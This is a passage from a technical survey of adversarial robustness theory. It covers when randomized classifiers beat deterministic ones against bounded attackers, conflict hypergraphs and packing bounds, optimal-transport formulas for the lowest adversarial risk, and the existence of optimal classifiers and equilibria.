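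Costs can also make randomness useful in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a favorable decision, such as a loan. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) let the decision-maker publish a distribution over classifiers and draw a new one for each applicant. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, rejection is worth −1, and changing features costs 1.5. A rejected applicant will change features to satisfy a known classifier, since the gain is 2. If the decision-maker instead tosses a coin between two classifiers that the applicant can't satisfy at once, the expected gain is only 1, so the applicant has no reason to change features.

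Randomizing does not always strictly improve accuracy when the best deterministic classifiers make some errors and two of them have no best response in common. Geary and Gouk conclude that it does, but their proof assumes that the applicants' best response is also the worst one for the decision-maker. This holds for an attacker in a zero-sum game, but not for a creditworthy applicant. Suppose there are only two classifiers, and everyone who would change their features to satisfy either one is creditworthy. Each classifier alone accepts these applicants after they change their features. If a coin toss decides which classifier is used, they no longer make the change, and both classifiers reject them.

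## Why the best classifier may have to be random with three or more classes

With two classes and no attack cost, a defender who may use any classifier never needs to randomize. With three classes, the defender may need to randomize even with only three data points. For example, suppose three equally likely points of different classes are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move each point by at most ε = 1. The attacker can move any two points to the midpoint between them, which is 0.95 from each. But no location is within reach of all three, because even the center of the triangle is 1.097 from each corner.

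A deterministic classifier can protect only one corner, since protecting two would require it to assign both labels to the midpoint between them. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 2/3, which a constant classifier attains. A randomized classifier can choose between two labels with equal probability wherever their balls of radius ε overlap, and output a ball's own label where no other ball reaches. The attacker then fools it with probability 1/2 at every corner, so its risk is 1/2.

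No classifier can guarantee an error rate below 1/2. Suppose the attacker splits the mass at each corner equally between the two nearest midpoints. Every midpoint then holds equal amounts of two classes, so any classifier errs on at least half of the data. This attack and the coin-tossing classifier form an equilibrium, and the randomization gap is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

The coin-tossing classifier is an even mixture of two deterministic ones. In each overlap, one answers with the label of the corner that comes first clockwise, and the other with the label of the other corner. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, because every corner borders one overlap where the classifier gives the wrong label. But for any given corner, the two classifiers fail in different overlaps, so no single perturbation fools both.

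García Trillos and colleagues gave the first counterexample of this kind in their 2022 paper on optimal transport with several classes. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) found it independently in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*.

The gap exists only for a narrow range of budgets:

| Budget ε | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk |
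|---|---|---|
| below 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0.95 to just below 1.097 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1.097 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Once the attacker can move all three points to the center, no classifier can do better than guess one label out of three.

Randomization helps only if the classes are also fairly balanced. When only pairs of balls overlap, the best randomized accuracy under attack is 1/2 or the share of the largest class, whichever is greater. If one class makes up more than half of the data, always predicting that class is therefore optimal. With shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best accuracy under attack is 0.4 for a deterministic classifier and 0.5 for a randomized one.

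### Conflicts and packings

The same reasoning works for any finite data set. Two points are in conflict if they have different labels and lie at most 2ε apart, so that the attacker can move both to the same place. Dai and colleagues record these conflicts in a conflict hypergraph, whose vertices are the data points. A hyperedge is a set of points that all have different labels and that the attacker can move to the same place. Each single point is also a hyperedge, and no hyperedge has more points than there are classes. In the triangle with ε = 1, the hyperedges are the three single points and the three pairs. At ε = 1.1, the set of all three points is also a hyperedge.

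Let pᵢ be the share of the data at point i, and let qᵢ be the lowest probability, over all places within reach of point i, that the classifier gives the right label. The classifier's accuracy under attack, which is 1 minus its adversarial risk, is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all points. The best randomized accuracy is then

max Σ pᵢqᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ over i in e of qᵢ ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e.

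The proof has to show that every classifier satisfies these constraints and that, for every q that satisfies them, some classifier achieves q. For the first part, take a hyperedge e and a place x′ that the attacker can reach from every point in e. Each qᵢ is at most the probability that the classifier outputs yᵢ at x′. The labels are all different, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

The other part starts from values qᵢ that satisfy the constraints and builds the classifier place by place. At a place x′, the classifier gives each class a probability equal to the largest qᵢ among that class's points within distance ε. The points with these largest values have different labels and the attacker can move them all to x′, so they form a hyperedge and their values add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to an arbitrary label. Wherever the attacker moves point i, the classifier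 gives the right label with probability at least qᵢ.

A deterministic classifier is either right everywhere within reach of a point or wrong somewhere there, so each qᵢ is 1 or 0. Conversely, if every qᵢ is 0 or 1, the construction above produces a deterministic classifier. The best deterministic accuracy is therefore the largest total share of any set that contains at most one point from each hyperedge. Finding the set with the largest share is the set packing problem, and letting each qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 gives its fractional relaxation. The randomization gap is the difference between the two optimal values.

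Only conflicts between pairs of points constrain the deterministic defender, because a set that contains two points of a larger hyperedge already contains a conflicting pair. Larger hyperedges add constraints only for the randomized defender. In the triangle, q = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) satisfies all the constraints if only pairs conflict. If the three points also form a hyperedge, q is ruled out because its values add up to 3/2 and the hyperedge allows at most 1.

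The attacker solves the dual problem, which assigns a weight zₑ ≥ 0 to every hyperedge so that the weights of the hyperedges containing point i add up to at least pᵢ. For each hyperedge, the attacker picks a common place and moves at most zₑ of probability mass there from each of the hyperedge's points. A classifier can be right on at most zₑ of the mass sent to that place, because each class contributes no more than that. Its accuracy is therefore at most the sum of the weights. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest such sum equals the best randomized accuracy, so this game has no duality gap and both players have optimal strategies.

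### The five-cycle

In the triangle, every pair of points is in conflict, but a gap can also arise when only some pairs are. For example, suppose five equally likely points of different classes are at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of 1.9, again with ε = 1. Neighboring corners are in conflict, but the other pairs, which are 3.07 apart, are not. This is a version of an example in the 2025 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues that defines the randomization gap.

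A deterministic classifier can protect two corners that are not neighbors, but any three corners include two neighbors, so the best deterministic accuracy is 2/5. A randomized classifier can set every qᵢ to 1/2, which gives an accuracy of 1/2. The attacker can prevent any higher accuracy by moving half of each corner's mass to each of the two adjacent midpoints. Each of the five midpoints then receives 1/10 of the data from each of two classes, and the classifier can be right about only one class at a time, so its accuracy is at most 5 · 1/10 = 1/2. The randomization gap is therefore 1/2 − 2/5 = 1/10.

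Longer odd cycles have smaller gaps, because the one extra point left unprotected is a smaller share of the data. With seven points, the deterministic accuracy is 3/7 and the gap is 1/14. In an even cycle, the deterministic defender can protect every other point, which is half of the data, so there is no gap.

The five points need only three classes. Labeling them A, B, A, B, C around the pentagon produces the same conflicts as five different classes, because neighbors still have different labels and points that share a label were never in conflict. Two classes are not enough, because two labels can't alternate around a cycle of odd length.

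### Why two classes have no gap

With two classes, every conflict joins a point of class 0 to a point of class 1, so the conflict graph is bipartite and has no odd cycles. By the threshold theorem, the two packing problems then have the same value. A threshold t keeps the points of class 0 with qᵢ > t and the points of class 1 with qᵢ > 1 − t. No two of these points can conflict, because their values would add up to more than 1. With three classes, a single t can't resolve all the conflicts, because two points that conflict with a third may also conflict with each other.

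Dai and colleagues point out that the best deterministic classifier is also harder to find when there are more than two classes. Efficient methods exist for two classes, but with three or more the problem is to find the heaviest set without conflicts in a general graph, which is NP-hard. A linear program can still find the best randomized classifier, although the number of hyperedges can make the program very large.

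### Three structures that can produce a gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues asked which finite data sets have a positive randomization gap. They proved that the conflicts must contain at least one of three structures:

- A missing clique is a set of points in which every pair is in conflict, but which the attacker can't move to one common place. The triangle is the smallest example.
- An odd hole is a ring of five or more points, odd in number, in which each point is in conflict only with its two neighbors.
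- An odd anti-hole is the reverse, a ring in which each point is in conflict with every other point except its two neighbors. With five points it is the same as a hole, so the smallest new case has seven.

The proof compares both optima with a third packing problem, in which the qᵢ add up to at most 1 over every clique, a set of points that all conflict with each other. Every hyperedge is a clique, so these constraints are at least as strict as the randomized defender's. They still allow any deterministic classifier, because it protects at most one point of each clique. The optimal value of this problem therefore lies between the optimal deterministic and randomized accuracies, and splits the gap between them into two parts.

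If no clique is missing, the cliques and the hyperedges impose the same constraints, and the part next to the randomized accuracy is zero. The other part is zero for all possible shares pᵢ exactly when the conflict graph is perfect. By a theorem of graph theory, a graph is perfect exactly when it has no odd hole and no odd anti-hole. The table gives one example of each structure, with equally likely points.

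| Example | Deterministic accuracy | Accuracy with clique constraints | Randomized accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle (missing clique) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Five-cycle (odd hole) | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Seven-point anti-hole | 2/7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/21 |

The anti-hole example in the table requires that the attacker can move all the points in any clique to a common place. This always holds when distance is measured by the largest change to any coordinate, as it often is for images. The points the attacker can reach from a data point then form a box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, so do their intervals in each coordinate. Intervals on a line that overlap pairwise all share a point, so the boxes do too. Missing cliques therefore can't occur with this distance, and the triangle example has no counterpart, but odd holes and anti-holes can still occur.

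Whether one of these structures produces a gap also depends on the shares. Suppose that one point of the five-cycle makes up a share s of the data and the other four divide the rest equally. If s is at least 1/5, the deterministic defender does best to protect this point and one that is not its neighbor, for an accuracy of s + (1 − s)/4. This accuracy reaches 1/2 at s = 1/3, and randomizing doesn't help when s is 1/3 or more. However, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that if a set of labeled points contains one of the structures, some choice of shares produces a gap.

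A computer can check for the three structures in polynomial time, but deciding whether the gap is at least a given number is co-NP-complete. One good enough deterministic classifier disproves that the gap is that large, but proving it requires showing that no such classifier exists. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conjecture that, unless P = NP, no necessary and sufficient condition for a positive gap can be checked in polynomial time.

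### How large the gap can be

The triangle example extends to any number of classes K. Each class has one point, at distance 1 from the origin along its own coordinate axis. The points are equally likely, and the attacker can move each one a Euclidean distance of up to ε = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Any two points are 2ε apart, so every pair is in conflict, but the attacker would need ε ≈ 0.816 to bring three points together. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one point, for an accuracy of 1/K, while a randomized one can reach 1/2. The gap is 0.4 with ten classes and approaches 1/2 as K grows.

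This construction relies on missing cliques and has only one data point per class. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore give another that uses odd holes and also works for the largest coordinate change. It starts from a graph without triangles, such as the five-cycle, and repeatedly combines six copies of the current graph into a larger one, using a method from a 1993 paper by Chung, Cleve and Dagum. Each step multiplies the number of points by six, but the size of the largest set without conflicts by at most four. The best deterministic accuracy therefore shrinks to at most two thirds of its previous value. The new graph still has no triangles, so no hyperedge contains more than two points and a randomized classifier can keep every qᵢ at 1/2. After five steps from the five-cycle, there are 38,880 points, the deterministic accuracy is at most 0.053, and the gap is at least 0.447.

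Turning such a graph into data requires points whose distances reproduce its conflicts. When distance is measured by the largest coordinate change, one coordinate per point is enough. Point i has the value 0 in its own coordinate, a value slightly below 2ε in the coordinates of the points it should conflict with, and a value slightly above 2ε in the others. Any graph can therefore arise from some classification problem, but these problems need many dimensions and an arrangement of points that is unlikely to occur by chance.

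With K classes, the gap on any finite data set is at most 1/2 − 1/K, which is 0 for two classes, 1/6 for three, and always below 1/2. The proof keeps only the constraints for pairs, which can only raise the randomized accuracy. It is a standard result that some optimal solution to this simpler problem uses only the values 0, 1/2 and 1. The points with value 1 don't conflict with each other or with any point of value 1/2, so a deterministic classifier can protect all of them, along with the most common class among the points of value 1/2. That class makes up at least 1/K of those points, while the randomized classifier gets half of them right, so the gap is at most 1/2 − 1/K. The triangle and its extension to K classes attain this limit.

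The same comparison bounds the ratio of the risks. Among the points with value 1/2, the deterministic classifier errs on at most a share 1 − 1/K, while the randomized one errs half of the time. Both may err on all the points with value 0. The best deterministic risk is therefore at most 2 − 2/K times the best randomized risk, so if a randomized classifier can bring the risk close to zero, a deterministic one can too.

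### What the computations on images show

Dai and colleagues computed bounds on the optimal risk for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets with a Euclidean budget. The full hypergraph for ten classes is too large, so they kept only hyperedges of up to two, three or four points. Dropping the larger hyperedges removes constraints on the defender, so the result is a lower bound on the best randomized risk. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the computation took about three minutes with pairs, almost three hours with triples, and more than a day with sets of four.

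Dai and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the best deterministic risk. In its simplest form, the method puts the points in random order and keeps each point that comes before all the points it conflicts with. The kept points have no conflicts among them, so a deterministic classifier can protect them all. They weighted the random order so that points with a high qᵢ in the pairwise solution tend to come early.

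Both optima lie between the two bounds, so the randomization gap can't exceed the distance between them. At small budgets the bounds nearly coincide, and Dai and colleagues expect little difference between deterministic and randomized classifiers there. The upper bound rises sharply from about ε = 3 on MNIST and ε = 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Beyond these budgets a gap is possible, but the bounds don't prove that one exists.

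For three classes, Dai and colleagues could compute the randomized optimum exactly. The table shows this optimum for the digits 1, 4 and 7 in the MNIST training set. It also shows the largest gap possible under the ratio above, which is a third of the risk for three classes.

| Budget ε | Best randomized risk | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 |
| 2.5 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.037 |
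| 3.5 | 0.259 | 0.086 |

For CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, Dai and colleagues report an optimal risk of 0 at Euclidean budgets of 1 and 2. This result also covers the common budget of 8/255 per color value, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount moves it a Euclidean distance of only 1.74. The training images therefore show no randomization gap at the usual budgets, so the gains of a few points that trained mixtures achieved on CIFAR-10 must have another source, such as the limits of the networks or of their training.

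These results are for finite samples, and a larger sample contains more conflicts. For the three digits at ε = 3, the optimal risk rises from 0.088 with 1,000 images per class to 0.110 with the full training set. Over all possible images, the risk could be higher still, and there could be a gap that is absent from the training set.

Larger hyperedges had surprisingly little effect. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, including the roughly 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting sets of four didn't change the bound. In the three-class problems, triples made a difference only when the risk was above 0.4. Triples matter mainly when many points have a qᵢ near 1/2, and few do at small budgets. The pattern of conflicts between classes may be part of the reason. On MNIST at ε = 3, the digit pairs 4/9 and 7/9 are much harder to separate than the rest. If these were the only conflicts, the graph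 would be bipartite, with the nines on one side and the fours and sevens on the other, and the gap would be zero.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, reached similar results with smaller samples and two kinds of distance. They used 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bounds from pairs and from triples were nearly identical when the risk was below 0.3. With four classes and 50 images each, they could also solve the full problem, and the pairwise bound almost always matched it up to the same level of risk. Above 0.3 the two began to differ, especially when the distance was the largest coordinate change. That fits the result on boxes, since with this distance every triple of points in mutual conflict adds a constraint. Because they computed only the randomized optimum,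 their experiments don't measure the randomization gap. They consider budgets with a risk above 0.3 of little practical relevance, since even a risk of 0.2 suggests training with a smaller budget.

Trained networks are much further from the optimum than any randomization gap could explain. Dai and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. At a budget where the optimal risk is close to 0, its risk on the training images was still about 0.6. Larger networks reduced the risk only at ε = 1, the smallest budget tested.

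## Whether optimal strategies exist for general data distributions

With finitely many data points, both players have optimal strategies because a linear program attains its optimum. Most real data come from a distribution over infinitely many possible inputs, and then we have to prove that optimal strategies exist. The adversarial risk of a classifier may be undefined, the result may depend on whether the attacker can move a point by exactly ε, and a sequence of ever better classifiers may not converge to any classifier.

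### Why existence is not automatic

A distribution assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, usually the Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. Let A be the region that a two-class classifier labels positive, and let B(A, r) be the set of points within distance r of some point of A. An attacker who can move each point by up to ε can make the classifier mislabel exactly those negatives that lie in B(A, ε). In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog show that B(A, ε) may fail to be Borel even when A is Borel, so the share of negatives in it may be undefined.

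The solution is to use a larger family of sets, the universally measurable sets. Every distribution on the Borel sets gives each of these sets a definite probability, as long as subsets of probability-zero sets also count as having probability zero. Pydi and Jog prove that B(A, ε) is universally measurable whenever A is a Borel set. In *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) prove that in Euclidean space B(A, ε) is universally measurable whenever A is, so a proof can expand a region repeatedly and still get a universally measurable set.

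The problem doesn't arise for an attacker who must move points by strictly less than ε, because the points from which they can reach A form a union of open balls, which is open. But this attacker can be much weaker. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* gives an example with one positive and one negative point, equally likely and exactly 2ε apart. An attacker who can move points by up to and including ε sends both to the midpoint and forces a risk of 1/2. If every move must be shorter than ε, the points can't meet, and some classifier has a risk of 0.

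The same paper proves that the two kinds of attacker lead to the same optimal risk for all but countably many budgets. The optimal risk never falls as the budget grows, and the attacker with strict moves does at least as well as either kind of attacker with a smaller budget. The two risks can therefore differ only at budgets where the optimal risk jumps, and a nondecreasing function has at most countably many jumps.

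Even when the risk is well defined, a classifier that attains the minimum may not exist. Suppose there is no attacker and both labels are equally likely at every input, so that every classifier has a risk of 1/2. A classifier can divide the space into stripes of width 1/n and label them alternately positive and negative. As n grows, the labels near any point average out to half positive and half negative, so the limit is a coin toss, which isn't a deterministic classifier.

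If such stripes are narrower than ε, an attacker can fool the classifier everywhere, and its risk is 1. More generally, adversarial risk is ordinary risk plus a penalty for the decision boundary. For small ε, the penalty is about ε times the density of the data along the boundary. In the Gaussian example with means ±1, the density at the threshold 0 is 0.242, so for ε = 0.05 the formula gives an increase in risk of 0.0121, close to the exact value of 0.0124. A classifier with many thin stripes has a long boundary and therefore a large penalty. This is why it can be possible to prove that an optimal classifier exists when there is an attacker, even though the best label can no longer be determined point by point.

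### The value for two classes as a transport cost

Optimal transport studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) use it to find the lowest adversarial risk for two equally common classes. If a positive and a negative point lie at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, so no deterministic classifier can classify both correctly.

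Let p₁ be the distribution of the positives and p₀ that of the negatives. A coupling of the two pairs positives with negatives. Charge a pair 1 if its points are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise, and let Dε be the lowest average charge of any coupling. The lowest adversarial risk is then

Rε* = (1 − Dε) / 2.

No classifier does better, because for any classifier f and any coupling, the number of protected points in a pair is at most 1 plus the pair's transport cost. The average number of protected points per pair is 2(1 − Rε(f)), since the classes are equally common. So 2(1 − Rε(f)) is at most 1 plus the coupling's average transport cost, and the coupling with the lowest average cost gives the strongest bound.

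The other half of the proof has to produce classifiers whose risks come arbitrarily close to this bound. It relies on Strassen's theorem, which states that

Dε = sup over closed sets A of [ p₁(A) − p₀(B(A, 2ε)) ].

If A holds more positives than there are negatives within 2ε of it, the surplus positives can't find a partner at no charge. The theorem says that the largest such surplus accounts for the whole cost. Given a set A, let the classifier label everything in B(A, ε) positive. It protects every positive in A, because the attacker can't move such a point out of B(A, ε). It also protects every negative outside B(A, 2ε), because reaching B(A, ε) from there takes more than ε. Its risk is therefore at most

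½ [ 1 − p₁(A) + p₀(B(A, 2ε)) ],

which approaches (1 − Dε)/2 as the surplus approaches its supremum.

The derivation uses the midpoint of each pair, which always exists in Euclidean space. In a space where every two different points are at distance 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can't move any point, yet the formula would treat every pair as indistinguishable. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this error by assigning 0 to a pair only if the attacker can move both points to the same location.

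For a finite sample, finding the optimal coupling is a matching problem that a computer can solve quickly. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, matched pairs from opposite classes that lay within 2ε of each other, and compared the resulting bound with the risk of an adversarially trained network. The network's risk exceeded the bound, and training stopped converging at Euclidean budgets beyond 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images are nevertheless the best separated of the three datasets, since the attacker needs a much larger budget to force a risk of 1/2 on them.

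### The formula on two Gaussians

In the Gaussian example, the classes have means ±1 and standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.5. One can compute Dε by guessing a coupling and a set A and checking that they give the same value, since every coupling gives an upper bound on Dε and every set gives a lower bound.

Shifting the positives left by 0.5 and the negatives right by 0.5 makes 61.7% of their mass overlap. The coupling pairs this overlapping mass in place. The two points of each such pair were originally exactly 1 apart, which is 2ε, so the charge is 0. The charge for the remaining 38.3% is at most 1 per pair, so Dε is at most 0.383. The set A of all points from 0.5 upward gives a matching lower bound. It contains 69.1% of the positives, and 30.9% of the negatives lie within 1 of it. The difference is 38.3%, so Dε is exactly 0.383. The lowest possible risk is therefore (1 − 0.383)/2 = 0.309.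 The threshold at 0 has this risk, so it is optimal among all classifiers.

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the general case of two Gaussians with opposite means ±m and the same covariance. An optimal attack shifts each class as a whole, and a linear classifier is optimal among all measurable ones. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker may change each by up to ε, the attack moves every feature mean toward zero by ε, but never past zero. Suppose m = (1, 0.3) and ε = 0.5. The attack moves the means to ±(0.5, 0), and the best classifier uses only the first feature, with an adversarial risk of 0.309. The classifier that is best without an attacker also uses the second feature. This lowers the ordinary error rate from 0.159 to 0.148 but raises the adversarial risk from 0.309 to 0.337. Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium for the hinge loss has the same structure.

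Pydi and Jog also derive a simpler lower bound from the Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest average distance that mass must travel to turn one class into the other:

Rε* ≥ ½ [ 1 − W₁ / (2ε) ].

In the Gaussian example, W₁ is 2, so this bound is positive only when ε is above 1. At those values of ε, the attacker can already make the two classes identical, so the lowest risk is 1/2. Computing Dε exactly is therefore worth the extra work.

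When one class is more common than the other, Pydi and Jog pair each point of the rarer class with a point of the more common class and leave the surplus unpaired. If u is the smallest possible fraction of the rarer class whose partners are more than 2ε away, the lowest risk is the rarer class's share of the data times 1 − u. With 80% positives in the Gaussian example, u is about 0.07, so the lowest risk is about 0.2 · 0.93 = 0.186.

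### A classifier that attains the minimum

The formula gives the infimum of the adversarial risk. Awasthi and colleagues prove that in Euclidean space some classifier, called an adversarial Bayes classifier, attains this infimum if at least one of the two classes has a density. The conference version of their paper didn't require a density. The extended version does, and it also corrects two errors and covers every norm.

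The proof starts with regions A₁, A₂, … whose adversarial risks approach the infimum. The regions may not converge, but their expansions B(Aₙ, ε) are unions of balls of radius ε, so they have no detail much finer than ε. Awasthi and colleagues show that, along some subsequence, almost every point eventually stays inside the expansions or eventually stays outside them.

Now let A be the set of points that belong to infinitely many regions of this subsequence, and compare its errors with theirs:

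- Suppose the attacker can fool A on a negative at x. Then some point a of A lies within ε of x. Since a belongs to infinitely many of the regions, x belongs to infinitely many of the expansions. Except on a set of volume zero, x then belongs to all of them from some n on, so the attacker can fool all later classifiers there too.
- Suppose the attacker can fool A on a positive at x. Then some point b outside A lies within ε of x. Since b belongs to only finitely many regions, all later classifiers label b negative, and the attacker can fool them at x too.

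Except on a set of volume zero, the later classifiers therefore also make every error that A makes. By Fatou's lemma, which bounds the average of a limit by the limit of the averages, the risk of A is at most the infimum. Only the argument for negatives ignores a set of volume zero, so only the negatives need a density. If the positives have a density instead, the proof works with the labels swapped.

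This theorem explains the earlier example, in which thresholds approached the value of 0.25 without reaching it. A point on the threshold counted as an error for either class, so the threshold at 0.75 failed on every positive. A defender who can choose any region can label all points at or above 0.75 positive, including the boundary. This classifier makes no errors on the positives and fails only on the half of the negatives at or above 0.5, so it attains the value of 0.25.

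Awasthi and colleagues also prove that some optimal classifier has no positive regions that are too thin, meaning that every point it labels positive lies in a ball of radius ε that it labels entirely positive. Labeling a point outside every such ball positive doesn't prevent errors on positive examples, because the attacker can move any positive example within ε of it into the negative region. But it may let the attacker cause errors on negative examples by moving them to that point. Relabeling these points as negative therefore never raises the risk. Some optimal classifier has the corresponding property for its negative region.

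The optimal classifier need not be unique. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that the union and intersection of two optimal positive regions are also optimal. It calls the classifier unique up to degeneracy when the defender can assign any labels to the points where two optimal classifiers disagree. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that the points where the probability of a positive label under an optimal attack exceeds 1/2 form a smallest optimal region, and the points where it is at least 1/2 form a largest one.

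### Pure and approximately pure equilibria

An equilibrium requires an optimal attack as well. Pydi and Jog prove that for two classes in Euclidean space, both optimal strategies exist and the duality gap is zero. Their proof uses a theory that Huber and Strassen developed in 1973 for statistical tests that tolerate contaminated data. It applies to any function v of regions that satisfies a few continuity conditions and

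v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

The share of negatives that the attacker can move into A satisfies this inequality, which has the same form as Bungert and colleagues' inequality for adversarial risk.

They call this a pure equilibrium because the defender uses a single deterministic classifier, but the attacker chooses a pair of distributions and may split the mass at a point. In the three-point example, with negatives at 0 and positives at −1 and +1, suppose that ε is now 1/2. The attacker can move the positives to −1/2 and +1/2 and send half of the negatives to each of those points, which forces a risk of 1/2. A constant classifier guarantees the same risk, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. An attacker who must move all the negatives to one point can match at most half of the positives and forces a risk of only 1/4.

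Pydi and Jog prove a weaker result outside Euclidean space. In any complete, separable metric space where every two points have a midpoint, the gap is zero. An optimal attack exists if the classes are equally common. The proof doesn't guarantee an optimal classifier, but for every δ > 0 there is a δ-approximate equilibrium with a deterministic classifier.

### Several classes and the barycenter problem

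With more than two classes, pairs are no longer enough, because the attacker may bring points of several classes to the same place. García Trillos and colleagues replace the pairing with what they call a generalized barycenter problem. (A barycenter of several distributions is a kind of average that lies as close as possible to all of them.)

Let μᵢ be the part of the data that belongs to class i, so that the masses of all the μᵢ add up to 1. The attacker moves each μᵢ to a new distribution νᵢ of the same mass. At any place, the best classifier names the class with the most mass there, so its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest measure λ that is at least as large as every νᵢ. The attacker's problem is therefore

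minimize (total mass of λ) + (cost of moving each μᵢ to νᵢ), subject to λ ≥ νᵢ for every i.

The cost is 0 for moves within the budget and infinite for all others. If the game penalizes the attacker for moving, the cost includes that penalty. The lowest risk of any randomized classifier, minus the attacker's cost, equals 1 minus this minimum.

In the triangle example with ε = 1, the optimal attack moves 1/6 of the data from each of two classes to every midpoint, so λ needs a mass of only 1/6 there. The total mass of λ is 1/2, which matches the best accuracy found earlier. The attacker wants the classes to overlap as much as possible, because overlapping mass counts only once in λ.

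García Trillos and colleagues also write this as a multimarginal transport problem, in which a coupling can join more than two distributions. For each group of classes, the attacker chooses how much mass to join at each combination of points, with one point from each class. The cost per unit of mass is 1 plus the minimum total cost of moving the points to a common place. Every data point must be in some combination, possibly alone. The hyperedge weights in the linear program for finite data are a special case.

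With two equally common classes, the only groups are pairs and single points. Suppose a share Dε of each class stays unpaired and the remaining 1 − Dε is paired. Each class has mass 1/2, so the pairs add (1 − Dε)/2 to the total, and the single points from both classes add Dε. Subtracting this total from 1 gives (1 − Dε)/2 again.

The dual problem describes the classifier and extends the defender's linear program for finite data. It assigns a number gᵢ(x) to each point x of class i. For a budgeted attacker, gᵢ(x) is the probability of a correct answer that the classifier guarantees at x, and both the constraints on these numbers and the way to build a classifier from them are the same as for finite data. García Trillos and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same value, so solving both yields a classifier and an attack.

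### A randomized classifier that attains the minimum

For general distributions, the dual problem may not have a solution made of continuous functions, and the construction can then run into the measurability problem. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* avoids this problem by softening the budget. In the softened game, moves up to ε are free, and longer ones cost n per unit of distance beyond ε, up to a maximum of n. This cost is continuous, so optimal continuous functions gᵢ exist and yield a measurable classifier. As n grows, the softened cost approaches the strict budget, and the paper uses optimal classifiers for the softened games to obtain a Borel-measurable classifier that is optimal for the original game.

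The theorem holds for any number of classes and gives an exact equilibrium between a randomized classifier and an attack. It assumes that bounded sets in the input space have compact closures, as they do in Euclidean space. The attacker's cost function must be symmetric, lower semicontinuous, and zero when a point doesn't move. A bound on the cost must also limit how far the attacker can move a point.

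Both penalties of Pinot and colleagues meet these conditions because their budget limits every move. The theorem therefore settles the question they left open, at least for a defender who may use any measurable randomized classifier. With such a defender, the penalized game has an exact equilibrium even when it has no pure one.

With two classes and no penalty, the threshold theorem converts an optimal randomized classifier into an optimal deterministic one. An adversarial Bayes classifier therefore exists even when neither class has a density.

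### How small changes in the data affect the optimum

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so researchers compute optimal risks from samples. This makes sense only if similar distributions have similar optima. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example of similar distributions whose optima are not similar.

Three equally likely points of different classes lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane. The distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences of their coordinates, and the attacker can move each point by up to ε = 1. All three points can therefore reach the origin, and the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third point is at (−1 − 1/n, 0) instead, it is more than 2 away from both other points, so the attacker can't move it to the same place as either of them. The attacker can still move the other two to the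 same place, where the best classifier gets half of their mass wrong. The lowest risk is therefore 1/3 for every n, however small the shift.

The optimal classifiers don't converge either. At the origin, the optimal classifier for the original points gives each class probability 1/3, while the one for the shifted points must give the third class probability 0.

In this example, every two points are exactly 2ε apart. With ε = 1.01, a small enough shift would change nothing. Random sampling would not produce the shift either, since every sampled point would be at one of the three original places. The example rules out a theorem that guarantees similar risks for all similar distributions under a strict budget, but it doesn't show that estimates from samples fail. Kim and Kwon also show that distributions that approach a limit can have much lower optimal risks than the limit, but not much higher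 ones.

To obtain stability, they replace the budget with a smooth penalty, such as (distance/ε)ᵖ with p > 1. The attacker can gain at most 1 from moving a point, so they never move one farther than ε, but shorter moves now have a cost too. For two equally likely points of different classes at distance r, the cheapest meeting place is the midpoint, and the lowest penalized risk is

½ [ 1 − 2 (r / 2ε)ᵖ ], or 0 if this is negative.

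The table compares this risk with the risk under a strict budget for ε = 1.

| Distance r | Penalty with p = 2 | Penalty with p = 10 | Strict budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.010 | 0.472 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0.151 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalized risk falls continuously as the distance grows, while the risk under the strict budget drops from 0.5 to 0 as soon as the distance exceeds 2. A large p brings the penalty close to the strict budget but also makes the fall steeper.

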